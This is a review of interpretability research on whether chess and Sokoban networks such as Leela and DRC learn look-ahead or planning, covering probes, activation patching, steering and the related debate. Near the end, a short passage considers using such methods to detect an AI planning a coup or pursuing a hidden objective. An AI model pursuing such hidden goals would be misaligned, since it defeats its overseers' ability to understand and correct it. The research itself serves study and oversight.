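The critic accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but thought the results ruled out calculation as a substantial source of its skill. A member of Jenner's team replied that the composed problems were probably too hard for the network to understand, in which case it would find many of the first moves partly by luck, because they looked natural. For its own puzzles, the team had excluded any that a much weaker network could solve, so that a correct answer would be better evidence that Leela had noticed the tactic. The team member predicted that the network would be less confident on the composed problems and would often go wrong later in the line.

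The critic had considered the same filter but rejected it, because people could then blame the network's failures on how the problems were chosen. The critic also argued that a network that learns to search should at some point need much less stored knowledge, and saw no sign of this in Leela. The reply agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store patterns and that look-ahead might account for only a small part of its strength. It disputed only the claim that the test had ruled out a larger role for look-ahead.

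The low estimates do seem to be good evidence that the network had not found most of these mates, which is more or less conceded in the reply. But composed problems differ greatly from positions in ordinary games, and the policy may use information that the value output does not. Miłosz and colleagues found a related mismatch in Lichess puzzles where their extra training later corrected the network's choice. The network's original value for these positions was almost exactly even, although its policy had usually ranked the winning move second or third. The policy can therefore rank a winning move highly even when the value output does not indicate a win.

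### Unfamiliar boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred moves. They removed from the training data every board that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and then tested the network on puzzles with such boards. It completely solved 54.7 per cent of them, compared with 58.8 per cent of puzzles with familiar sets of pieces.

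The network did worse in full games from unfamiliar starting positions. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, against a version of Stockfish adapted to the game. Against Lichess players, however, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, while people, like the network, rely on patterns and openings they know.

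The results are consistent with a network that can handle short forced lines on strange boards but relies on familiar patterns in quieter positions. Heuristics could also explain the puzzle result, because a rule about which squares a queen attacks would apply equally to a third queen. This network is also far weaker than Leela's, so its failures in Chess960 may not carry over to Leela's network.

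The networks' weaker performance on longer mates and their success on puzzles with unfamiliar pieces come closest to showing look-ahead. Their low estimates of the chance of winning in composed problems are the best behavioural evidence for heuristics. None of the tests shows that a network compares several lines. To learn more, researchers have to examine a network's internal workings. Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela and found that it represents future moves.

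A more decisive behavioural test would require control over the training data. In the comments on Jenner's post, the critic proposed removing one type of mating attack from the examples that teach a network to recognise forced mates, while keeping it in those that teach move choice. The network should still recognise that the position is winning if it follows the line to its end, but not if it relies on stored patterns. Jenner expected the network to pass if the type of attack was very narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. Jenner also thought a pass was more likely if the outputs for mate recognition and move choice shared most of the network, so a pass would be easier to interpret if they shared very little.

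## Signs of look-ahead inside the Leela chess network

Jenner began the project convinced that a network as strong as Leela's had to be doing something like search. In a 2024 podcast interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Daniel Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network. They settled for a broader claim, that the network represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move.

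### The network and the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied the 15-layer Leela transformer, which has 360 attention heads. Leela normally takes in the past eight board positions, but patching needs altered copies of a board, and it is hard to invent a believable history for each copy. Leaving the history out usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the network's output a great deal, for no clear reason. The team therefore trained the network a little further until it behaved the same with or without a history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original, and heads the team had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

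They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a known best line of at least three moves. A move here means one player's turn. In the knight puzzle, the knight's jump to g6 is the first move, Black's capture the second and the rook's mate the third.

The team used a second network with 390,000 parameters, about 0.4 per cent of Leela's size, to find positions where simple heuristics were likely to fail. They removed every puzzle in which this small network gave any of the solver's required moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that there was one clear line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

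The filter favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the puzzles that pass it, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that just moved, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects the team later found are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the rest.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

The policy computes a move's score from its starting and landing squares, so the team guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. In the knight puzzle, the rook will land on h4, so that is the square to examine. The original board and the altered copy, which has a pawn on h6, are identical at h4.

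In the early layers, patching has the most effect on h6, the only square where the two boards differ. In the middle layers the most important square is h4, where the rook would land, and in the late layers it is g6, the knight's landing square, where the policy reads off the knight move. Information that something blocks the h-file seems to reach h4 before g6. This order would be expected if the network first computes that the rook move fails and then lowers its score for the sacrifice that prepares it.

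The pattern holds across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These largest effects average 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent. The comparison is strict because it sets the largest of 61 effects against the effect of a single square specified by the hypothesis.

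The second move's square shows no such effect, and the team is unsure why. The opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may need little computation to find it. Hiding the best reply would also not make the first move look any worse.

### One link among 1.5 million

If the network computes on h4 that the rook gives mate, some component has to carry that result to g6. The team patched the output of each attention head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 links carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The team describes this as moving information "backward in time".

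They then deleted that single link. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Deleting the head's other 4,095 links together did much less harm. The network has about 1.5 million such links on any board, so deleting just one is unlikely to have so large an effect through general damage.

In most puzzles, however, the loss was smaller. The result also depends on the opponent's reply. When the reply lands on a different square from the first move, deleting the other 4,095 links does more harm than deleting the one link. L12H12 may have another function in those positions.

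Other heads seem to help compute what the third move would achieve. Each one mostly links squares that a particular piece could move between. The team found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They cut the links that carry information out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting the links out of h4 in every rook head, except the link to d4, where the rook starts. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but these heads could no longer pass on what a rook there would attack.

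For this test the team used only puzzles whose lines continue after the third move, so that the third move still had consequences to analyse. In 60 per cent of them, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the links in heads for other pieces, or the links out of a random square, had little effect. This test affects far more puzzles than the L12H12 test, but it is less precise, since it cuts about 1,800 links when the piece is a rook. The same heads probably also have simpler functions unrelated to look-ahead.

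### Reading out the third move

These interventions show that the third move's landing square matters, but not that the network represents the move itself. To test this, the team trained a probe modelled on L12H12. The probe starts from the first move's landing square, t, and gives every square y on the board a score:

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y is the list of 768 numbers that the network stores for square y after a given layer. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe converts the 64 scores into the probability that the third move lands on each square. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square where the piece starts.

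After layer 12, the probe identified the right landing square in 92 per cent of the puzzles held back for testing. The same kind of probe scored 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, and random guessing would score under 2 per cent. Even a random network therefore preserves some useful information about the board, but most of the 92 per cent must come from what Leela has learned.

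Even so, the network may only have computed useful features, such as the weak squares around the king, from which the probe derives the move. Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret. When the team removed the probe's direction from the activations, play often got worse, but random changes did similar damage. They had no experiment in which adding a direction from the probe changed the network's move.

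The probe shows that the network contains information about a future move, and the interventions show that the network uses what it stores on that move's square. Either result alone would be much less convincing evidence of look-ahead.

The team got broadly the same results when they measured Leela's estimated chance of winning (its value output) instead of the probability of the right move, so the same squares and heads matter for both. Leela's estimate in these puzzles depends on information about the third move, whereas its low estimates in composed problems suggested that it had not detected the mate.

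Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the three analyses and obtained a probe accuracy of 90 per cent on puzzles that the network solves. They also found similar signs of look-ahead in positions where it plays the wrong move. They used the original team's code and the same network, so their results support the original measurements more than the interpretation of them.

### Longer lines and other kinds of position

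Cruz extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. Cruz also labelled each puzzle by the squares its successive moves land on, to separate different kinds of position. The knight puzzle is 1-1-2, because Black captures on the square where the knight landed and the rook then moves to a different square.

| Landing squares | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square |
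|---|---|---|
| 1-1-2 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, and the solver plays elsewhere | Strong |
| 1-2-3 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 1-2-2 | The solver captures the piece with which the opponent replied | Weak |

The same ordering appears later in the line. The fifth move's square matters a great deal when the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the solver then plays elsewhere, but hardly at all when the solver's fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. It seems to respond to the relation between three successive moves, wherever they occur in the line.

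This is useful evidence for a shared mechanism, because there is no obvious reason why a network that stored each long combination separately would treat different stages of the line alike. However, one type of five-move puzzle contradicts Cruz's hypothesis about L12H12, and the seven-move results only partly fit the ordering.

Other heads do similar work in other positions. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate. L12H17 is more important when it does not, and seems to matter only in longer lines. L13H3 plays a smaller part. For some types of puzzle, no single head stands out. The network evidently does not use the same procedure on every board.

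Cruz's claim that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead is the least secure. The count includes the move the network is choosing. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect, and a probe for that move does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz also had to relax the filters to get about 2,200 puzzles of this length. The evidence for the fifth move is considerably better, at least in the types of position where its square matters.

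Cruz also found that probes can predict the opponent's replies with high accuracy, even though patching the squares of those moves has little direct effect. A winning line must work against the opponent's best reply, so a network that looked ahead properly would need this information. The probes show that the network contains it, but nobody has shown how, if at all, the network uses it.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies a single network that can play at different skill levels without any change to its weights. At higher levels, attention in deeper layers becomes more important. The paper compares this with the finding that people plan further ahead as they improve. The comparison is only suggestive, because deeper layers could hold finer heuristics instead of longer look-ahead.

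### Two lines at once

All the published tests by Jenner and colleagues follow a single line of moves, and they list this among their main limitations. In the forum post, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but calls the team's evidence for this anecdotal.

One piece of evidence for look-ahead came up in the interview with Filan. The team set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a winning attack. The network's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. The network seemed to represent that either move would be enough to win. The team never published this test because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles.

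Cruz found a larger set by searching about 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each move also had to lead to a predictable continuation, and the important squares of the two lines had to differ. Cruz also excluded checkmates because the network seems to treat them differently, and only 609 puzzles remained.

For the two lines, A and B, patching the square where B's first move lands made the network favour A, which is unsurprising because the policy computes its scores from such squares. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect. The network's preference for A over B therefore seems to depend partly on what B would lead to two moves later.

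The probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's. The experiment's result does not require a separate step in which the network compares the two lines. But if the network scores each first move by the continuation that follows it and plays the move with the higher score, it already meets a modest definition of search.

This is the best evidence so far that Leela searches, but it is limited. The effects are smaller than with a single line, and each group of puzzles that Cruz plots contains 36 to 111 positions. In at least half the puzzles, the network's two probabilities were noticeably unequal. The third move's square in line B might also matter for some ordinary positional reason. Improving only the rejected line would be a more convincing test.

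Cruz found that L12H12 carries information back along each of the two lines without mixing them. The exceptions were a few positions that Cruz composed, in which two first moves both lead to mate. In these positions, the head also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that this may reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could just as well be an error, since such positions may never have arisen in training and the network sometimes failed to play either mate.

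Lin and colleagues studied a larger Leela network with 32 heads per layer and found a similar separation. They approximated its computation with thousands of features, each responding to something fairly specific, and traced the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, only about 13 of the 100 appeared on both lists. When the network rated one move clearly higher, the overlap fell to about three.

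The network therefore prepares its scores for rival moves largely in parallel. A search could work this way, but so could a set of heuristics that judges each move separately. The design of the policy also encourages this separation, because it scores each move from its start and end squares. The overlap figures do rule out a network that settles on one move early and develops only that one.

### Could stored patterns produce the same results?

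The commenter who proposed that Leela stores the knight sacrifice as a pattern thought that these methods could not settle the question even in principle. With enough examples, a network could learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would harm it too. The commenter argued that the experiments show that the information is present, but not how it got there. The commenter would play this sacrifice instantly in a blitz game, from recognition alone.

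Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two accounts. A network might learn only that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4, or it might learn the same thing for the whole h-file, for rook mates anywhere, for mates by bishops, or even for attacks that trap a queen. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and regarded the attention heads as the best sign that one mechanism serves many kinds of position. The critic answered that the argument holds without a sharp boundary, as long as some part of the range is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the team's results.

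The critic is right that the importance of h4 alone proves little, but the shared heads are harder to explain without look-ahead. In thousands of puzzles with different pieces and squares, one head tends to link the landing squares of the first and third moves, and it does something similar with the fifth. If Leela had a separate pattern for each combination, it would be odd for so many of them to depend on the same link. The critic could reply that the patterns share a mechanism, but a mechanism that passes the result of any later move back to an earlier one is most of what Jenner means by look-ahead.

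The geometry of chess could also explain these signs of look-ahead. Leela receives a code for which squares a piece could reach from each square, so we should expect its heads to follow the movements of pieces. Lin and colleagues show Leela using such facts in the position where it misses a mate in one. The queen can capture on h7 because a bishop on d3 protects that square and no black rook defends it. When the researchers copied a feature for the rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent. The network was combining facts about the current board and did not need to represent a later one.

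Some of the features they found lie between the two. One responds to squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. It covers part of a future line without representing any particular sequence of moves. Monroe and colleagues also found features for forks and pins in a network of similar design, and a player can use such patterns without looking ahead.

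The test on the piece-movement heads is the best evidence against this objection. In the knight puzzle, no rook stands on h4 yet, so a rook's lines from that square would be of little use in a network that represented only what the pieces attack now. Cutting the corresponding links in other puzzles did a great deal of harm, but only in the heads for the piece due to arrive. The network seems to apply what it has learned about how pieces move to a piece that is not there yet. Leela probably builds its look-ahead from this geometry, which may be why the method works so well in chess.

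The selection of puzzles limits how far these findings generalise. Jenner and colleagues say they did not tune the filter to improve their interpretability results. But Jenner recalls that results on ordinary puzzles were noisy and often small, and that they became cleaner as soon as the team discarded puzzles the weaker network could solve. The reported averages therefore describe positions where look-ahead is unusually visible. The mechanisms seem to be much less common in random positions, though the team has only informal evidence for this.

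Even in the filtered set, some puzzles show no effect. Jenner told Filan that the team could explain many of those they inspected, but that this should perhaps not convince anyone else. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always takes place, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a circuit off completely, and that heuristics often determine the move without it. Filtering the puzzles does not undermine the claim that Leela can look ahead, but it does mean that nobody can use these figures to estimate how much of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead.

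### Between lookup and planning

On the scale from lookup to planning, Leela's network has reached look-ahead. There is good evidence that it looks ahead to the third move of forced tactical lines, especially after a sacrifice, and reasonable evidence that it looks ahead to the fifth move in some types of position. Heuristics surely still matter, both in quiet positions and in choosing which lines to follow. It is plausible but unproven that the network performs a narrow form of search, scoring two or three moves by their continuations. Cruz concludes more cautiously that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

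None of this work is evidence of a general planner, since nobody has shown that Leela's look-ahead can be used for anything except finding good chess moves. This is partly why Jenner calls the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". Much of the concern about learned search involves systems with an explicit goal that could direct a general search, and the team did not expect Leela to be such a system.

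One reader of the post was more hopeful, suggesting that if the method worked on more capable systems, people might identify the future actions that justify an AI's present ones, and so learn whether it was planning a coup, even without finding an explicit goal. Jenner agreed that an explicit goal might matter less than the post had implied, but saw several obstacles. Chess has simple, exactly known rules, and stronger engines can supply the correct reason for a move. For an AI acting in the real world, researchers might not have a single example where they knew for certain why it acted.

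Jenner also pointed out that the results show little about Leela's objective. If the network were optimising for something other than winning that usually coincides with it, these experiments would probably not have detected this.

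## Chess solutions the network finds and then overrides

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues instead studied puzzles that it gets wrong, and found thousands in which the right move is the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output.

### Reading a move out of every layer

The logit lens, which researchers first applied to language models in 2020, feeds the activations from an earlier layer into the output stage that normally receives those of the last layer. (A logit is a raw score before it is converted into a probability.) The result shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that earlier layer. This can work because each layer adds a correction to a square's list of numbers instead of replacing the list, so early and late lists have roughly the same format.

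The method has to be adapted for Leela. Most language models don't rescale this running total between layers, but Leela rescales it twice in every layer, and its policy output is trained on numbers that have gone through all the rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the network to the end but set everything the later layers would add to zero. They keep the later layers' scaling factors and remove their learned constants. Keeping the rescaling steps' constants instead changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

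*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some language models, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output. Sandmann and colleagues avoided it because they wanted to study where earlier layers disagree with that output.

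A lens reading also doesn't show why the network favours a move. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* applies the lens to Maia 3, a network that imitates human players. In 500 positions where a knight can attack the king and queen at once, the knight move's score most often jumps at the attention step of the sixth of eight layers. But the best move in every position is a knight move, and the most relevant attention head's pattern matches how a knight moves. As the post acknowledges, the jump might therefore relate to knight moves in general rather than forks specifically.

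### A long plateau and a late rise

Sandmann and colleagues measured how good the readings are by entering each one in a tournament as a separate player. Each pair played 400 games. The reading from the input, before any layer had run, rated 351. The last intermediate reading, after layer 13 (the 15 layers are numbered from 0), rated 1,670, and the full network rated 2,268.

Most of the improvement comes late. The rating rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 over the last three layers, with more than half of that gain coming from the final layer. The pattern was similar when the readings played other programs on Lichess.

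The rise begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that carries information about later moves back to the first move's square. Look-ahead may therefore contribute to the rise, but the late layers also do many other things.

The network's preferred move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle that it solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives mate on h6, much as in the g6 puzzle. The knight move first leads at layer 6. A losing queen check leads at layers 9 and 10, and at layer 12 moving the rook to h6 immediately gets 52 per cent. The final output gives the knight move 88 per cent. The rook move is the end of the winning line, played one turn too early. The network may be working on the third move before it rates the first highly, although the rook move also creates a threat of its own.

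### A mate that disappears

In another puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate on the next turn, but the network doesn't play the capture.

| Reading | Tournament rating | Probability of queen takes f1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 0.5% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 | 51.8% |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 60.3% |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 88.3% |
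| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 30.6% |
| Output | 2,268 | 5.8% |

The output's favourite, at 37 per cent, is a queen retreat to c8. Stockfish judges that this leaves Black almost five pawns behind.

The high probability after layer 0 probably doesn't come from look-ahead, since a rule that favours captures by the queen would be enough to produce it. Black's queen can make four captures in this position, and together they receive 98 per cent of the probability after that layer. At layer 12, the mating capture rises from 60 to 88 per cent, while the other three, all of which lose, fall from a total of 30 per cent to 6. By this point the network somehow distinguishes the mating capture from the losing ones.

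### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the network ranks the right first move highest at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They collected 8,648 examples from Lichess, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the line had reached that move, so that it could at least follow up the winning idea.

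Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and 98.3 per cent begin with a sacrifice, a capture or a check. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Forgotten puzzles also occur in several other Leela networks.

Look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. Patching the third move's landing square has an unusually large effect, as in solved puzzles. A probe identifies that square in up to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also do worse on the forgotten set, which may explain some of the difference. In the queen puzzle, deleting the single L12H12 link from the third move's square to the first's cuts the probability of the mating move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so look-ahead still supports the right move at the output, although other influences outweigh it.

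The value output favours the board after the right move in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles. The network gives the solver an average winning chance of 21.6 per cent on the original board and 75.6 per cent after the right move. It therefore identifies a good position once the move has been played, but this doesn't show that it predicted that position from the original board.

When the network's estimates for the boards after each legal move are weighted by the policy's probabilities, the average winning chance is 23.0 per cent, almost the same as the lower figure. The value output evidently reflects what the network is likely to play. The low estimates in composed problems may partly have the same cause. If so, they are somewhat weaker evidence against look-ahead than they first appeared.

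### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was displacing the solutions. To measure it, they borrowed the hand-written evaluation terms of the 2016 Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For any term c, a layer's preference is

Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's reading gives to move m. For example, suppose a reading gives 60 per cent to an attack that lowers the safety of the player's own king by 20 points and 40 per cent to a defence that raises it by 10. The preference is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 = −8. If a later layer swaps the two probabilities, it becomes −2, so the later layer is more cautious.

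The researchers averaged these preferences over 10,000 positions from computer games. Early and middle layers tended towards moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers gave more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

A change in preferences could accompany the loss of the solutions without causing it, so the researchers intervened to test this. They calculated how small changes to a layer's activations would alter the full network's preference for a given term, then averaged the result over all squares and positions. This gave a list of 768 numbers, a direction along which the network becomes more or less cautious. They then added a multiple of this direction to every square's activations while the network worked on puzzles, a technique called steering.

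The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, using a change about half as large as the activations. On 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose the setting, it recovered 71.7 per cent. Changes in fifty random directions helped much less.

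The experiment shows that the activations along this direction affect whether the network plays the solution. The added numbers were identical for every puzzle and came from ordinary games, so the information about which move wins in a particular position had to come from the network.

It is less clear that caution is what the direction represents. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so a push towards aggressive moves should raise the score even of a player that relies on rules of thumb. The same setting also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that had never led at any layer, compared with 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones. The gap suggests that forgotten puzzles are closer to being solved, but part of the benefit must be a general preference for forcing play. (These percentages imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, about two-fifths of the network's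 failures.)

Sandmann and colleagues tested a related objection, that the directions simply favour captures, checks or sacrifices. Terms that distinguish these kinds of move more sharply tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related terms, including the opponent's threats, steer considerably better than this relationship predicts. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot describe how the network implements its caution.

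Lin and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in a larger Leela network, using a method that does not depend on the logit lens. They traced the network's failure to play a mate in one to features that put too much weight on defensive considerations around the g2 pawn. Their evidence is a single detailed case.

### Could a heuristic have found the moves?

The most serious doubt about forgotten puzzles is that the right move may come first at an intermediate layer by luck, in which case the network hasn't overridden a calculation when it drops the move. Each puzzle gives the right move about 15 chances to come first, and the early readings are erratic and favour captures. Since nearly all the solutions begin with a forcing move, some of them should lead at some layer by chance.

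Sandmann and colleagues have two answers. First, they checked how often look-ahead is present. They counted it as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square did more harm to the right move than 95 per cent of patches to random squares did. By this measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

Second, they tested whether the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led after layer 13, and deleted the single look-ahead link in L12H12. The right move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles. Deleting all the head's other 4,095 links had this effect in only 9.8 per cent, and deleting just the strongest of those had it in 5.8 per cent. When they deleted both the look-ahead link and the corresponding link in L13H3, which partly duplicates it,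 the right move lost its lead in 44.4 per cent.

These controls are strong evidence that look-ahead produces some of the solutions. But the right move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles even after both cuts. The researchers reasonably call their figures lower bounds, because the information could travel by other routes, but a heuristic may also have been enough in many of these positions. In 56 per cent of all forgotten puzzles, the right move had already lost its lead by layer 13, so this test doesn't cover them. The evidence supports the claim that Leela sometimes calculates a win and then plays something else, but not that it does so in all 8,648 puzzles.

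### Why training leaves the override in place

The search results that the network learned to match would rarely have favoured the quiet moves in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on these puzzles, it chose the right move in 99.4 per cent of them, giving that move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

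The more likely explanation is that caution helps in ordinary positions and carries over to exceptional ones. Most moves that give away a queen are blunders. A network with only 15 layers can follow few lines and will sometimes miss the defence that refutes an attractive sacrifice, so it makes sense for training to give less weight to moves found by look-ahead. The final layer removes the right move from first place in many forgotten puzzles, but it adds 598 rating points over whole games. In the puzzles the network solves, the right move ranks first after layer 13 only 76.7 per cent of the time, and the final layer moves it into first place in the rest.

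The complete engine still solves most of the forgotten puzzles by searching. It solves 53.7 per cent with a search of eight positions, 92.0 per cent with 128 and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. If the policy comes from layer 13 instead, searching eight positions is enough to solve 75.3 per cent. The override therefore makes the engine search more positions but rarely prevents it from finding the win, whereas a network that plays without a search program cannot correct the mistake this way.

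### Finding look-ahead without knowing what it decides

Leela contains both shallow patterns and deep problem-solving, and the two compete to determine its output. Participants in the 2021 dispute often treated them as alternatives. The finding is closer to the gradual blending of heuristics and reasoning that Ngo and Shah expected than to a sharp change in which planning takes over. It also partly matches what Yudkowsky expected, because training produced a reusable procedure for following forced lines.

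Yudkowsky had warned against overlooking consequentialism in a system because no single part shows it. A researcher who found look-ahead in Leela could make the opposite mistake by assuming that it determined the moves. That assumption would have led to wrong predictions in many of the positions where look-ahead matters most. Predicting such a network's moves also requires knowing how strongly its habits weigh against its calculations. That balance was easy to shift in Leela, where adding the same few hundred numbers at one layer brought back most of the forgotten solutions.

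## Planning and heuristics in small networks trained on puzzles and arithmetic

Researchers have found parts of a look-ahead procedure in Leela, but they cannot yet trace it from the board to the chosen move. They can give fuller explanations of much smaller networks trained on simpler tasks. Some of these networks learned to plan, some learned a general method that involves no planning, and others learned a collection of rules of thumb.

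### Learning Sokoban from rewards alone

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several kinds of network on 900,000 such levels. Unlike Leela's network, which learned to match the results of a search, these networks received only rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each step. Any planning they learned was therefore not copied from a search program.

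Their best network, called a DRC, has three layers and only about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, or weights. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and passes information between neighbouring squares. Before each move, the network runs the three layers three times with the same weights, and it keeps the stored numbers for the next move. It therefore has the loop and the memory that Leela's network lacks.

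The researchers compared it with other general-purpose networks and with three designs with built-in planning. I2A simulates possible futures with a model of the game, ATreeC is structured like a search tree, and VIN repeatedly updates the value of each place on a map. The table shows the share of new levels each network solved.

| Network | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
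| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (has a memory, but not arranged by square) | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

To test whether extra computation helps, Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The DRC solved about 5 per cent more levels in a harder set, but the LSTM did not improve. The DRC also generalised to levels with more boxes than those in training, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent with seven boxes.

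We would expect this from a network that plans, but Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, and good heuristics might also produce those effects.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also output "never". The probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, and predicted far better from the network's activations than similar probes did from the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

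The routes also improved over time. When the researchers kept the player still for five steps, the arrows predicted the network's later actions increasingly well. In some levels, the network first represented an obvious route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to the same place. The network normally took the short way. They added the probe's "never" signal to squares on the short route and a single arrow pointing into the long one, leaving the network to supply the rest of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the whole level the long way. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

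| Layer edited | Player takes the long way | Random edit | Box takes the long way | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits' success rates varied widely, and some were quite high, so the results for boxes in the first layer are not very impressive. The other results are good evidence that the routes are plans, because a stored reaction to each board would not easily explain why adding one arrow led the network to complete a different route.

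These levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on their own DRC, using difficult standard levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. There is no comparable result for chess, partly because Sokoban has no opponent whose replies could disrupt the plan.

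Their edits changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan, so it evidently keeps recomputing the plan instead of fixing it at the start.

The same researchers noticed that the player sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, although every step costs points. They suspected that this gives the network time to finish its plan. Most of the circles begin in the first five steps, when a bad push can still ruin the attempt. Making the player wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the player then followed the same path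 for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

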